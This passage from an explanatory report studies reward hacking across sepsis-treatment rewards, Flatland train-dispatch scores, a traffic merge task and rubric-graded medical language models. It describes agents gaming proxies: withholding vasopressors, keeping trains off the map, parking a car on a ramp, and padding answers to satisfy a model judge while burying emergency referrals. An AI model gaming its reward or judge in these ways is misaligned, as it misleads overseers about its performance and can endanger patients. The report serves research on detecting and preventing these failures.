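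Removing the drug dose as a measure of illness stops the reward from discouraging treatment, but encourages too much treatment instead. Xu and colleagues warn that a reward of 1 point for keeping mean blood pressure between 70 and 80 would probably lead to reward hacking, because the agent could earn it by giving drugs that raise pressure. A designer needs a separate estimate of the drug's harm to the patient, which SOFA was never meant to provide.

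### SOFA-2

Physicians revised the score in 2025. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* describes a structured survey of experts, followed by tests on 3.34 million patient encounters. The revision gives fewer points for low doses of norepinephrine. *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* notes that a very low dose scored 3 points under the old rules. *SOFA-2 Update*, a newsletter summary, lists 2 points for a combined dose of norepinephrine and epinephrine below 0.2 µg/kg/min. A mean arterial pressure below 70 mmHg is still listed at 1 point.

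Stopping norepinephrine at 0.15 would therefore improve the new score by 1 point, compared with 3 points on the old one. Higher doses still add more points, so the incentive to reduce them remains. The new score also counts only infusions that last at least an hour, according to *Prognostic discrimination of SOFA-2 vs. SOFA-1 and incremental information from cardiovascular scoring*. An agent might avoid the points by giving shorter infusions, but it has little opportunity to do so if it sets doses every four hours.

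The revision had a different purpose, to update the score for current drugs and equipment. The new score predicts death about as well as the old one. In Deveci and colleagues' study of 222 patients, the old score got 0.843 and the new one 0.845 on a standard measure of how well a score separates survivors from those who die, where 1 is perfect. Tests of prediction can't reveal the flaw, because they use patients whose doctors weren't trying to lower the score.

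SOFA has another flaw that also matters for rewards. Lambden and colleagues explain that patients who die drop out of the average score, which can make the treatment group with more deaths look better. They suggest giving patients who die the maximum score or adding a penalty for death. Fox and colleagues needed a similar fix when their glucose reward favoured ending the episode.

### Hazards that clinicians defined

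Some of the AI Clinician's developers later worked with safety engineers to check its advice against a list of dangerous decisions. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) used expert opinion and published research to define four hazards, covering too little and too much of each treatment. Expert clinicians refined the definitions over several rounds. The table shows how often human clinicians made each decision when the situation arose. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient has enough fluid.

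| Hazardous decision | Situations in the records | Clinicians took it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, with mean pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose, with mean pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, with mean pressure of 55 or less and low central venous pressure | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid dose, with normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres already accumulated | 9,409 | 37.4% |

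The first hazard includes the case that a SOFA reward encourages, in which a patient has low blood pressure but receives no vasopressor. A physician could define this hazard without knowing anything about reward functions, and developers could then count how often any agent's advice met the definition.

Across 984,269 decision points, the original AI Clinician recommended 20,079 hazardous decisions, 6.6 percent fewer than the 21,489 that human clinicians made. It was safer on three of the hazards, and the difference on the third hazard in the table was not statistically significant. Its reward was based on survival and did not include any of these hazards.

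Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a decision in the training records met one of the definitions, and retrained the agent. They found by trial and error that 30 points were needed to change the policy. The retrained agent made 18,929 hazardous recommendations, 6 percent fewer than before. Festor and colleagues emphasise that this is 12 percent below the clinicians' total, but about half of that difference existed before retraining.

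One likely reason is that the penalty was too small. Survival and death are 200 points apart, so an agent will choose a decision with a 30-point penalty if it estimates that the decision raises the chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points. Some of its estimates are based on few patients, so it could easily estimate a gain that large by mistake. If the retrained agent still sorted patients into 750 groups, it also had to give the same advice to everyone in a group, including patients on both sides of a blood-pressure threshold. Blocking the hazardous doses would have avoided both problems, but it would also have ruled out those doses for patients who need them.

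Doctors deliberately raise blood pressure after certain brain haemorrhages, and they may leave low pressure untreated in someone who is dying. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude dying patients but expect that some remained. When clinicians make a decision labelled "hazardous" more than half the time, the definition probably includes many reasonable choices as well as mistakes.

Festor and colleagues also examined which patients received hazardous care. Patients whose low blood pressure went untreated tended to have lower SOFA scores, and they suggest that doctors tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The link may also be partly due to how SOFA is calculated. If the score and the treatment decision are taken from the same block of time, a patient who gets no vasopressor automatically scores up to 3 points less than one who does.

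The study can't show that retraining would save lives. The retrained policy's estimated value was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for the clinicians. On a scale where survival earns 100 and death −100, 99.5 would mean that at least 99.7 percent of patients survived, and 0 would mean that about half died. About 22 percent of patients died in the AI Clinician's original data, so neither implied survival rate is believable. Festor and colleagues expected the value to fall because the new reward contains extra penalties. The count of hazardous decisions is more useful because it doesn't depend on those estimates.

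### Asking clinicians for the reward

Recent work tries to build more clinical knowledge into the reward from the start. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) combines factors linked to death with indicators from treatment guidelines. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses clinical narratives to compare patients' courses, then learns a reward from those comparisons. The narratives can record things that a score leaves out, but clinicians wrote them to document care, not to specify what an agent should aim for.

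Xu and colleagues use a language model to choose the important measurements and explain each choice, and clinicians then check both the choices and the explanations. The model then writes many candidate reward functions based on the patient's stability, how recent the measurements are, and the burden of treatment, and Xu and colleagues use three statistical tests to select the final one. The clinicians thus do their check before the formula has its signs, weights and caps, which caused most of the trouble in Raghu and colleagues' reward.

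One of the three tests uses SOFA again, favouring rewards that agree with a combination of survival and the share of time that SOFA stays close to its value on admission. As printed, the formula treats a large improvement the same as a large deterioration, so a patient whose score improves from 12 on admission to 2 stops earning credit. Xu and colleagues describe the term as measuring an increase in SOFA, so the code may be right and the printed formula wrong. A clinician could catch the error by applying the formula to one recovering patient.

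They report that policies trained with their rewards scored 60 to 77 percent above clinicians on three intensive-care tasks. Those scores come from the same family of estimates in which giving no treatment scored higher than doctors' actual practice, so they are weak evidence of how the policies would affect patients.

Tests with physicians have so far mostly examined how they respond to AI advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to test how the AI Clinician's suggestions affected prescribing. A May 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, concludes that most evidence for AI guidance on fluids is still retrospective and calls for prospective studies focused on safety.

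In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), critical-care physicians chose treatments for patient cases with AI advice. Experts had rated the possible treatment combinations in each case, so the researchers could score both the advice and the physicians' decisions without SOFA or an estimate of survival. Such ratings take a lot of expert time and cover only a limited set of cases. But they apply directly to doses, so an agent can't improve its rating by changing a measurement, and developers could use them to check a policy trained on any reward.

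## Trains, cargo and traffic: scores for delay and throughput

Unlike a learned policy for treating sepsis, a train-dispatching agent can be watched at work, because developers can run it on a simulated railway. The Swiss Federal Railways (SBB), which run more than 10,000 trains a day, worked with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, to build a simple simulator called Flatland. *Flatland-RL* (Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues, 2020), whose contributors include researchers from SBB and the German railway Deutsche Bahn, explains that SBB needs about 30 percent more capacity and hopes to manage traffic automatically. SBB has adapted some of the best methods from the first contest to its own scheduling data, so the contest's score could influence real timetables.

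A Flatland map is a grid of track where each cell can hold only one train. At every step, the agent tells each train to go forward, turn, stop or carry on. Trains break down at random, and they can't reverse on open track. If two trains meet head-on on a single track, they block the track and any train that needs to pass for the rest of the episode. *Improving Sample Efficiency and Multi-Agent Communication in RL-based Train Rescheduling* (2020), an entrant's account of the first contest, warns that one wrong decision can set off a chain reaction of such blockages. Each train starts off the map and enters only when the agent orders it to, so the agent can always keep it off the map.

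### Trains that cost nothing

In the first contest, in 2019, a train lost points while it was on the map and had not reached its target, but lost none if it never entered. A contestant, vetrov_andrew, reported this in the forum thread *Rewards function calculation bug*, dated October 6, 2019 on AIcrowd.

An organiser who signed as Erik replied that the team had noticed the same thing while training agents, and suggested that contestants subtract the missing points themselves. Then vetrov_andrew pointed out that the flaw also affected the contest's score, because a contestant could improve the total by ordering some trains not to enter. Erik agreed and promised to penalise trains for leaving late.

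The flaw probably had less effect on the ranking than on training. In *Descriptions of the reward function*, a thread started by the user ghabs, the organisers explained that they ranked entries first by the share of trains that arrived and used the reward to break ties. An entry that sent out no trains would therefore have fallen in the ranking. But sending out no trains was the best possible policy for an agent trained only on the built-in reward. Erik didn't describe what the organisers' own agents had done, so the thread documents the flaw and its discovery but not a particular exploit.

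### The score since 2020

The 2020 rule closed the gap. As Laurent, Watson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Flatland Competition 2020*, every train loses 1 point per step until it reaches its target, whether it is on the map or not. An episode lasts at most

T = 8 × (width + height + trains / cities)

steps, rounded down, and the score for one map is

score = 1 − (points lost by all trains) / (trains × T)

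Each train also gains 1 point if all of them arrive. This bonus is meant to encourage cooperation, but it is worth no more than arriving one step earlier.

The 1 at the start of the formula matters because the contest added up a team's scores on all the maps it solved in eight hours. Mohanty and colleagues print a version that leaves out the 1 and adds up only the lost points, so each extra map would lower a team's total. The software probably never ranked entries that way, since the aim was to solve as many maps as possible.

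The 2021 contest, Flatland 3, introduced timetables. A train that arrives on time loses nothing, and a late one loses 1 point per step of delay. A train still on its way when the episode ends loses its delay so far plus the number of steps it would still need. For a train that never departed, AIcrowd's *Flatland Environment* gives a separate rule for cancellations:

points lost = cancellation factor × (shortest travel time + buffer)

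The Flatland Association's *flatland.envs.rewards module* sets the factor to 1 and the buffer to 0 by default. For the 2026 contest, the association's *Evaluation Metrics* raises the factor to 5 and sets penalties of 250 points for a collision and at least 100 for a train that departs but never arrives.

The table applies these rules to a train that needs 40 steps for its journey and is due at step 60. The episode lasts 508 steps, the limit for a 30 × 30 map with seven trains and two cities. The 2019 column assumes a loss of 1 point per step on the map.

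| What the train does | 2019 | 2020 | Flatland 3 defaults | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves at once and arrives at step 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits off the map and arrives at step 80 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Gets stuck halfway | 508 | 508 | 468 | 468, plus any collision penalty |
| Never leaves | 0 | 508 | 40 | 200 |

Under the Flatland 3 defaults, this train receives a smaller penalty if it never runs than if it arrives more than 40 steps late. Real dispatchers also cancel trains, and passengers may prefer a cancellation if another train follows soon, but the formula has no term for how long they would wait. It also gives the shortest journeys the smallest cancellation penalties, however many passengers are on board.

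Published accounts of the 2021 rule disagree about how it scores a train that never entered. *Scalable Rail Planning and Replanning with Soft Deadlines* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), which describes the program that won the 2021 contest, treats such a train like any other unfinished train. The train in the example would then lose 488 points, not 40, and an agent would have almost no reason to cancel it. An agent trained on one version and scored under the other could cancel too many trains or too few.

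Later versions of the software added intermediate stops, with default penalties that have a similar flaw. A train loses 1 point for skipping a stop and 0.2 points for each step it arrives late. A train more than five steps late therefore loses fewer points by skipping the stop, and the Flatland Association's *ECML 2026* confirms that the simulator doesn't force trains to make their stops. The 2026 contest deducts 50 points for a skipped stop and 0.5 for each step of lateness, so skipping loses fewer points only when a train is more than 100 steps late. The association doesn't explain why it raised these penalties, and no published account links the change to an agent's behaviour.

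### When to hold a train back

Holding a train at its starting point can also be the right decision. Suppose two trains need the same single track in opposite directions, and each trip takes 40 steps. Under the 2020 rule, they lose 80 points in total if they leave together and get past each other, but 1,016 if they block the track. If the second train waits until the first has arrived, they lose 120 in total.

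Waiting therefore costs 40 points more than a successful joint departure, while a blockage costs 936 more. Waiting is better whenever the chance of a blockage p satisfies

936p > 40, or p > 4.3%

If a blockage would also trap the other five trains on the map, waiting is better once the chance of a blockage exceeds 1.2 percent. A good dispatcher should therefore hold trains back quite often, and a reviewer who sees a train waiting at its station can't assume the agent is exploiting the score.

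Cancelling the second train is a more drastic way to avoid the same blockage. In 2020, cancelling scored better than having both trains leave together only if the chance of a blockage exceeded 50 percent. The Flatland 3 defaults lower that threshold to about 4 percent, and the 2026 factor raises it to about 21 percent if the collision penalty is ignored. Waiting still scores better than cancelling in this example, but on a crowded map the wait may be so long that cancelling scores better.

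### What the learning agents did

The first agents that Mohanty and colleagues trained often blocked the track. On small maps with five trains, most of their methods brought 71 to 86 percent of trains to their targets, compared with 67 percent for a simple program that always took the shortest path.

Most contestants then wrote their own rewards. Laurent and colleagues warn that if the penalties for unwanted behaviour are too strict, agents may learn never to enter the map. If the reward for an intermediate goal is too large, agents may collect it and never reach their targets. Laurent and colleagues don't say how many teams had these problems.

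The best learning team in 2020, JBR_HSE, gave each train 10 points for arriving, took away 5 for a deadlock, and added 0.01 points for each cell of progress towards the target. A train that stays at home earns nothing under this reward. Ignoring the small reward for progress, and assuming the deadlock penalty applies once, sending a train pays if its chance of arriving is above one third:

10 × 1/3 = 5 × 2/3

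The team added a much stricter rule outside the reward. A separate program estimated each train's chance of arriving and at first released only trains whose chance was above 92 percent, then gradually lowered the threshold. This strictness makes sense because a train's own reward leaves out the losses of the trains it blocks.

JBR_HSE scored 214 points and brought 78.5 percent of its trains to their targets. Netcetera, the second learning team, scored 181 points and brought in 88.1 percent. JBR_HSE ranked higher because it got through 336 maps in eight hours and Netcetera only 229, although Netcetera averaged 0.79 points per map against 0.64. Part of that difference in averages arose because the later maps were harder. The organisers intended this trade-off between speed and score per map, since a railway needs new plans quickly after a breakdown. Netcetera judged its own agent too cautious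 on large maps. A conventional planning program won the contest with 297.5 points and 98.6 percent of trains reaching their targets.

In *Multi-Agent Path Finding via Tree LSTM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give the clearest measurement of trains not departing. They trained agents for Flatland 3 in phases. In the first phase, they used a weighted sum of the simulator's reward, a bonus for arrivals and a penalty for deadlocks. In the second, they dropped the simulator's reward and added a bonus for departures.

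| | Trains that departed | Trains that arrived | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, no departure bonus | 79.0% | 70.0% | 0.859 |
| Second phase, with departure bonus | 99.2% | 86.2% | 0.920 |

About a fifth of the trains never departed in the first phase. Most of them could evidently have reached their destinations, because arrivals rose by 16 percentage points when departures rose by 20. The agents had therefore been too cautious even by the contest's own score. However, the second phase continued training the same agents, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra practice. The low default penalty for cancelling a train could also have contributed to the agents' caution if the simulator used it, but the formula that Jiang and colleagues print does not include this lower penalty.

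Jiang and colleagues' finished agent scored 125.3, compared with 27.9 for the best learning entry in the contest and 141.0 for the best planning program. They addressed the excess caution by changing their training reward, not the contest's score. The organisers tied only one change in the official score to a reported flaw, the change they promised in 2019.

### Cargo and other planning contests

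The US Air Force Research Laboratory runs a similar contest for air cargo. *Airlift Challenge* (2024) describes a task in which planners must deliver urgent supplies through airports with little room to taxi or park, and replan when something goes wrong. The first contest, in 2023, drew 20 registered users and two high-quality submissions. There seems to be no published account of an agent exploiting the contest's scoring rule, but so few entries would hardly have tested the rule.

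There is also little evidence of flawed scores in inventory control, warehouse dispatch and power-grid contests. These scores may be better, or developers may fix bad rewards during training and never report them, so the lack of reports isn't a good reason to trust the scores.

### The car that stopped on the ramp

Road traffic offers a fully documented exploit, although machine-learning researchers wrote the flawed score on purpose. Pan and colleagues used a simulator called Flow, in which most cars follow a standard formula for human driving, going as fast as they can and braking when they get too close to the car ahead. The agent controls the acceleration of a few other cars. It receives only the position and speed of those cars and of the cars immediately in front of and behind them.

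The true goal was short journeys with little acceleration. The researchers wrote four flawed versions of it. The first penalised acceleration too little, which did no harm according to their summary of the results. The second penalised lane changes too little, the third measured speed only near the merge, and the fourth replaced journey time with the average speed of all cars. These three worsened performance on the true goal, and the harm appeared abruptly as the models grew.

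Average speed is a natural choice for a traffic score. Flow's code includes one reward equal to the mean speed of the vehicles and another meant to reduce delay. In ordinary traffic, raising the mean speed usually also reduces delay, because congestion lowers speeds and lengthens journeys.

They come apart when one car can get out of everyone else's way. Suppose N cars drive along the highway at speed v while one waits on the ramp. If the waiting car merges, all N + 1 cars travel at v − d, where d is the slowdown. If it stays parked, the average speed is

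N × v / (N + 1) = v − v / (N + 1)

Leaving one driver parked on the ramp gives the higher average whenever the slowdown d is greater than v / (N + 1), so the threshold falls as the number of highway cars rises. At 30 metres per second, a slowdown of just over 1.4 metres per second is enough with 20 highway cars, and about 0.7 with 40.

Only the larger models learned to park the car, and the average journey time got much longer. To study the effect of size, Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. They also kept the model's size fixed and rounded its accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer control left the flawed reward about the same but reduced the true one, so a developer who improved only the car's controls could make the outcome worse without seeing much change in the score.

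In simulated runs, the average-speed reward was the only one tested that correlated negatively with the true goal. Checking this correlation would have revealed the parked-car failure, but it would have missed several others, in which flawed rewards led to harm despite a strong positive correlation. The check also requires a measure of the true goal.

Automatic monitoring worked less well. The researchers collected 23 policies for the average-speed task, labelled seven of them problematic, and compared each policy's actions with those of a small model known to merge acceptably. Their best detector ranked a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 71 percent of the time. The other two did so 53 and 55 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. A person watching a playback of the ramp would probably have noticed the stopped car almost at once.

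*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, uses the same merge and describes the same exploit. Its reference policy is a model trained to copy the simulator's human-like drivers. These drivers do merge, so a penalty for departing from their behaviour discourages parking even if nobody foresaw that exploit. The penalty also discourages good tactics that human drivers don't use, and it needs a reference policy that already performs reasonably well.

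### What an average leaves out

Delay and throughput scores add up the results for many users, so small gains for most of them can offset a large loss for one. If one train in ten arrives 100 steps late and the rest are on time, the total delay is the same as if all ten arrive 10 steps late. Squaring each delay before adding would give 10,000 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. But a planner may well prefer the first case if the late train carries freight and the other nine carry passengers, and Flatland gives both kinds of train the same weight.

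The 2026 rules add large penalties for cancellations and unfinished journeys, which makes it harder to sacrifice a train. They also cap each train's loss at the length of the episode, so that the score stays between 0 and 1. The cap partly undoes the penalties for a train that is already doing badly. In the 508-step example, a train stuck halfway has already lost 468 points, so a collision, normally a 250-point penalty, takes away only 40 more.

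An average also depends on which journeys it counts. In 2019, Flatland's total left out trains that never entered the network. A city would make the same omission if it calculated average journey time only from completed journeys, because a car stuck on a ramp never completes one. A transport planner could find both problems by comparing the number of journeys counted with the number people wanted to make, without studying the agent.

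## Medical checklists used to train language models

Developers cannot directly measure the quality of a written answer to a medical question, such as one from a worried parent, so they have a second language model grade the answer against a checklist. Physicians have written thousands of these checklists, and language models have written many more. In 2026, several research teams found that training on checklist scores can produce longer, more comprehensive answers that are worse at telling people what to do.

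### How a checklist becomes a reward

In rubric-based reinforcement learning the agent is a language model, and a whole answer counts as a single action. Each question comes with a rubric, whose criteria each carry a number of points. Criteria with negative points describe things the answer shouldn't do. Training repeats these steps for thousands of questions:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often eight or sixteen.
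2. The judge, another language model, reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets.
3. A program turns the judge's decisions into a reward, usually by a weighted sum.
4. Training makes answers that scored above the group's average more probable, and the others less so.

The weighted sum is

reward = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

with anything below 0 counted as 0. Because the last step only compares answers with one another, an answer that omits something vital can still gain if it beats the other answers on minor points.

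### HealthBench

The best-known medical rubrics are in HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries took part. According to the National Law Review, they helped define the criteria, wrote the rubrics and checked the judge's grades against human judgement. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench*, a guide to the test, gives an example in which an answer to a patient starting insulin earns 5 points if it "explains indication for insulin therapy".

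Most of these criteria apply to only one conversation. Physicians also agreed on 34 consensus criteria that apply to many conversations and concern the main decision, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral.

OpenAI built HealthBench as a test, and critics immediately objected to using a model as the judge. Girish Nadkarni, head of artificial intelligence at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, warned that this "may hide errors shared by both model and grader", as quoted in HealthDay's *OpenAI releases HealthBench dataset to test AI in health care*. Human judges are imperfect too, since the average physician scores 0.65 on a measure of agreement with physicians' grades, where 1 is perfect.

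The National Law Review reports that physicians who responded to the conversations without AI help scored lower than the most advanced models. Physicians may know less than the models in some areas, but they may also write shorter answers, which meet fewer criteria.

### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the most thorough experiment on what this kind of training does to medical answers. The team trained two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions, using the usual weighted sum of criteria as the reward. Language models generated the training criteria, which came from the public collection RubricHub. Physicians wrote the two sets of criteria that the team later used to check the results.

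The first check, rubric coverage, is the ordinary HealthBench score on the criteria for each conversation. The second, appropriateness, uses only the consensus criteria. Neither set of criteria appeared in training, but coverage resembles the training reward much more closely because both add up points for many specific items.

Training raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. A developer who looked only at the usual HealthBench score would have seen an improvement. Most of the decline in appropriateness came early. In a repeat run that saved the smaller model every 50 steps, it had already fallen by 20 points at the first check.

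After training, the model wrote about four times as much. It answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case. One requires that the emergency referral not be "overly verbose, unclear, or indirect". In another answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

The team also showed two judges from different companies pairs of answers, without a rubric or any indication of which model wrote which. Among pairs with a clear winner, one judge preferred the untrained model 66 percent of the time and the other 94 percent.

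A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rather than a physician, graded the trained model's answers using the physicians' criteria. On HealthBench, its agreement with physicians was 0.62, close to the 0.65 agreement among physicians, and it matched them exactly on emergency referrals.

### How extra advice makes up for a missed referral

When a score is a weighted sum, a response can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. The following invented rubric is for responses to a parent whose three-week-old baby has a fever and should go to hospital at once.

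| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to take the baby to emergency care now | 9 | met | missed |
| Lists danger signs | 5 | met | met |
| Explains that fever at this age can mean a serious infection | 4 | met | met |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 4 | missed | met |
| Recommends regular feeds | 4 | missed | met |
| Warns against aspirin | 4 | missed | met |
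| Reward | 30 in total | 18/30 = 0.60 | 21/30 = 0.70 |

The long answer scores higher even though it omits the most important instruction, the referral. The physician or model that wrote this rubric gave the referral 9 points, more than any other item, but three easy reminders are worth 12 together.

An answer that met every criterion would score 1, but training may not produce that answer because some criteria are harder to meet than others. A small model can add a line about feeding to almost any answer, but it can't reliably do the clinical reasoning needed to recognise an emergency. The reward per point is the same for both, so the model learns to earn the easy points first. If it does add the referral, it gets all 9 points even when the referral comes after two pages of other advice, unless a criterion specifies where the referral should go.

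### Length, judge and weights

Long answers were the most obvious possible cause, so the team halved the maximum answer length in training. It also tried changing the criteria's weights, combining them in different ways, and penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The table shows the results for the smaller model.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average characters |
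|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, revised weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for change | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
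| Groups rewritten with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

Answers that were 42 percent shorter were hardly more appropriate. The penalty for change restored most of the lost appropriateness, but only because the model learned little under it.

The team revised the weights by tripling the points for critical criteria, removing points for formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalising needless tests. Tripling the points for the referral would have fixed the invented rubric above. But real training checklists have about 30 criteria, only about four of them critical, so most of the points still come from non-critical criteria.

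The result also holds across evaluating judges, although its size varies. Appropriateness fell by 28 points according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19 according to GPT-5.6-luna and 8 according to Doubao-lite, a relative of the model that judged the answers during training. After training, Doubao-lite also passed many more criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed, so the trained model had probably learned to some extent to satisfy that family of judges. The team changed the judge only for evaluation, so it can't rule out that training with a different judge would have led to a smaller fall.

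The training data did not cause the problem. When the team fine-tuned the untrained model to imitate RubricHub's sample answers, each of which was the best of six by rubric score, its appropriateness rose to 66.3 and its coverage roughly matched that of the best reinforcement-learning run. Picking the best of six answers optimizes the rubric score much less than hundreds of training steps do, which may be why the same kind of checklist did no harm here. Outside medicine, however, the larger model lost 12 points on a test of graduate-level science after imitation training.

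### Criteria that must hold together

Under clinical protocols, good advice on fluids doesn't make up for a missed emergency. ProRubric, a fix for checklist scoring, sorts each checklist's criteria into two to five groups, such as recognising an emergency or explaining the tests to expect. A group earns its points only if the answer meets all its criteria. A language model does the sorting once, before training.

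If the first three criteria in the invented rubric form one group and the last three another, the short answer still scores 0.60 but the long one falls to 12/30, or 0.40. Grouping also changes what the model gains by learning. Suppose it now gives the emergency instruction in 20 percent of its answers and meets the other two criteria in that group 90 percent of the time each, independently. The value of moving one criterion from never met to always met is then

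- for the referral, 9/30 = 0.30 under the sum and 18/30 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.49 under grouping
- for the danger signs, 5/30 = 0.17 under the sum and 18/30 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.11 under grouping

Grouping thus shifts the reward towards whatever the answer most often lacks.

ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause. An answer that meets the clause's condition, such as delaying urgent care, earns no credit for the group, whatever else it contains. The clauses resemble the hazards that clinicians defined for sepsis treatment, but a language model writes them.

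Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Asking the judge for a single overall score recovered slightly more, so the all-or-nothing rule may not be essential. Under both rewards, no criterion earns points alone.

ProRubric reached 36.8 on appropriateness, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The team argues that the untrained model scored well because it gave cautious answers that left out most of what the rubrics required. That is a fair point about coverage, but a parent with a sick baby may well prefer such an answer. Of the two judges who saw no rubric, one preferred ProRubric's answers and the other preferred the untrained model's. ProRubric still adds the groups' points together, so points for extra material can make up for a failed group. Its answers also remained more than three times as long as the originals.

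### Editing answers before training

The team also devised a test that needs no training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases in known ways and recorded how the edits changed the reward, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups, wording unchanged | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
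| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer changed each reward by about one point, a rough measure of the noise. Under the weighted sum, mentioning a relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by less than one. An answer would therefore score higher if it dropped its key recommendation and added one medical term, and training later produced something close to this.

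A physician could take part in this test without reading a formula, by choosing edits that should clearly raise or lower the score and checking whether they do. The test can also be done before training, whereas watching playbacks requires a trained agent. However, it depends on someone thinking of the right edits.

The test shows what a reward favours, but someone must still judge whether that would do harm. In the team's experiments outside medicine, adding relevant but unrequested material raised the reward by 18.9 points in creative writing and 10.8 in science. After training, a separate appropriateness score rose by 16 points in creative writing and fell by 11 in science. The team has no firm explanation for why the score rose in creative writing.

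Even under ProRubric, deleting the key recommendation lowered scores by only 2.2 points. One likely reason is that many answers had already failed the relevant group and had no points left to lose there. The judge may also have missed the deletion.

### Judge errors and rubric flaws

A model can earn undeserved reward because the judge credits it with criteria it didn't meet, or because it meets the criteria but the rubric leaves out something important. Better judges help only with the first problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained on RubricHub's model-generated criteria and used HealthBench's physician-written criteria only for testing.

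To find judge errors, the researchers trained one medical model with a weak judge and another with a strong one. Every 25 training steps, they had three leading models check the criteria for which the judge had newly given credit. The share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent with the weak judge and stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the strong one. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, only implied the required statement, or said something on roughly the right topic.

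The weak judge's flaws also showed up on HealthBench, which was graded by yet another model. The score of the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, even as the training reward kept rising. With the strong judge, the score rose until step 350 and then held steady.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that takes less compute. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, had it write answers, and measured the probability the same model assigned to those answers without the rubric. This probability stopped rising within 100 steps of when the three-model panel's scores peaked, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

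To find rubric flaws, researchers asked the same panel to compare the model trained with the strong judge to the untrained model, first with the rubric and then without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent without it. On a scale of 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness.

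Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly reward including content. They used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while those that check for errors or forbid something carried 8.6 percent. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but can hardly list every way it might mislead. During training, the model came to satisfy more of the criteria that reward presence and slightly fewer of those that check for errors or forbid something.

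HealthBench is better balanced, at 76.1 and 22.5 percent. The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench's questions and physician-written rubrics and found a weaker form of the same pattern. Ratings without the rubric fell by 0.24 points overall, compared with 1.02 on the RubricHub questions. The table's percentages count only questions on which a majority of the panel picked a winner both with and without the rubric.

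| | RubricHub test | HealthBench test |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the criteria | Language models | Physicians |
| Change in completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Change in factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Change in conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Preferred with the rubric but rejected without it | 70% | 33% |

This may mean that physicians write better rubrics, but the questions also differed. The model never trained on the physicians' criteria, so the comparison can't show how reliable those criteria would remain during training.

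Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up the scores for each criterion. Its results support both explanations. Grouping the existing criteria raised appropriateness by 8.9 points. Keeping the weighted sum but adding one criterion raised it by 8.2 points; the new criterion required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. ProRubric with the extra criterion reached 43.1, higher than with either change alone, but 11 points remain unexplained.

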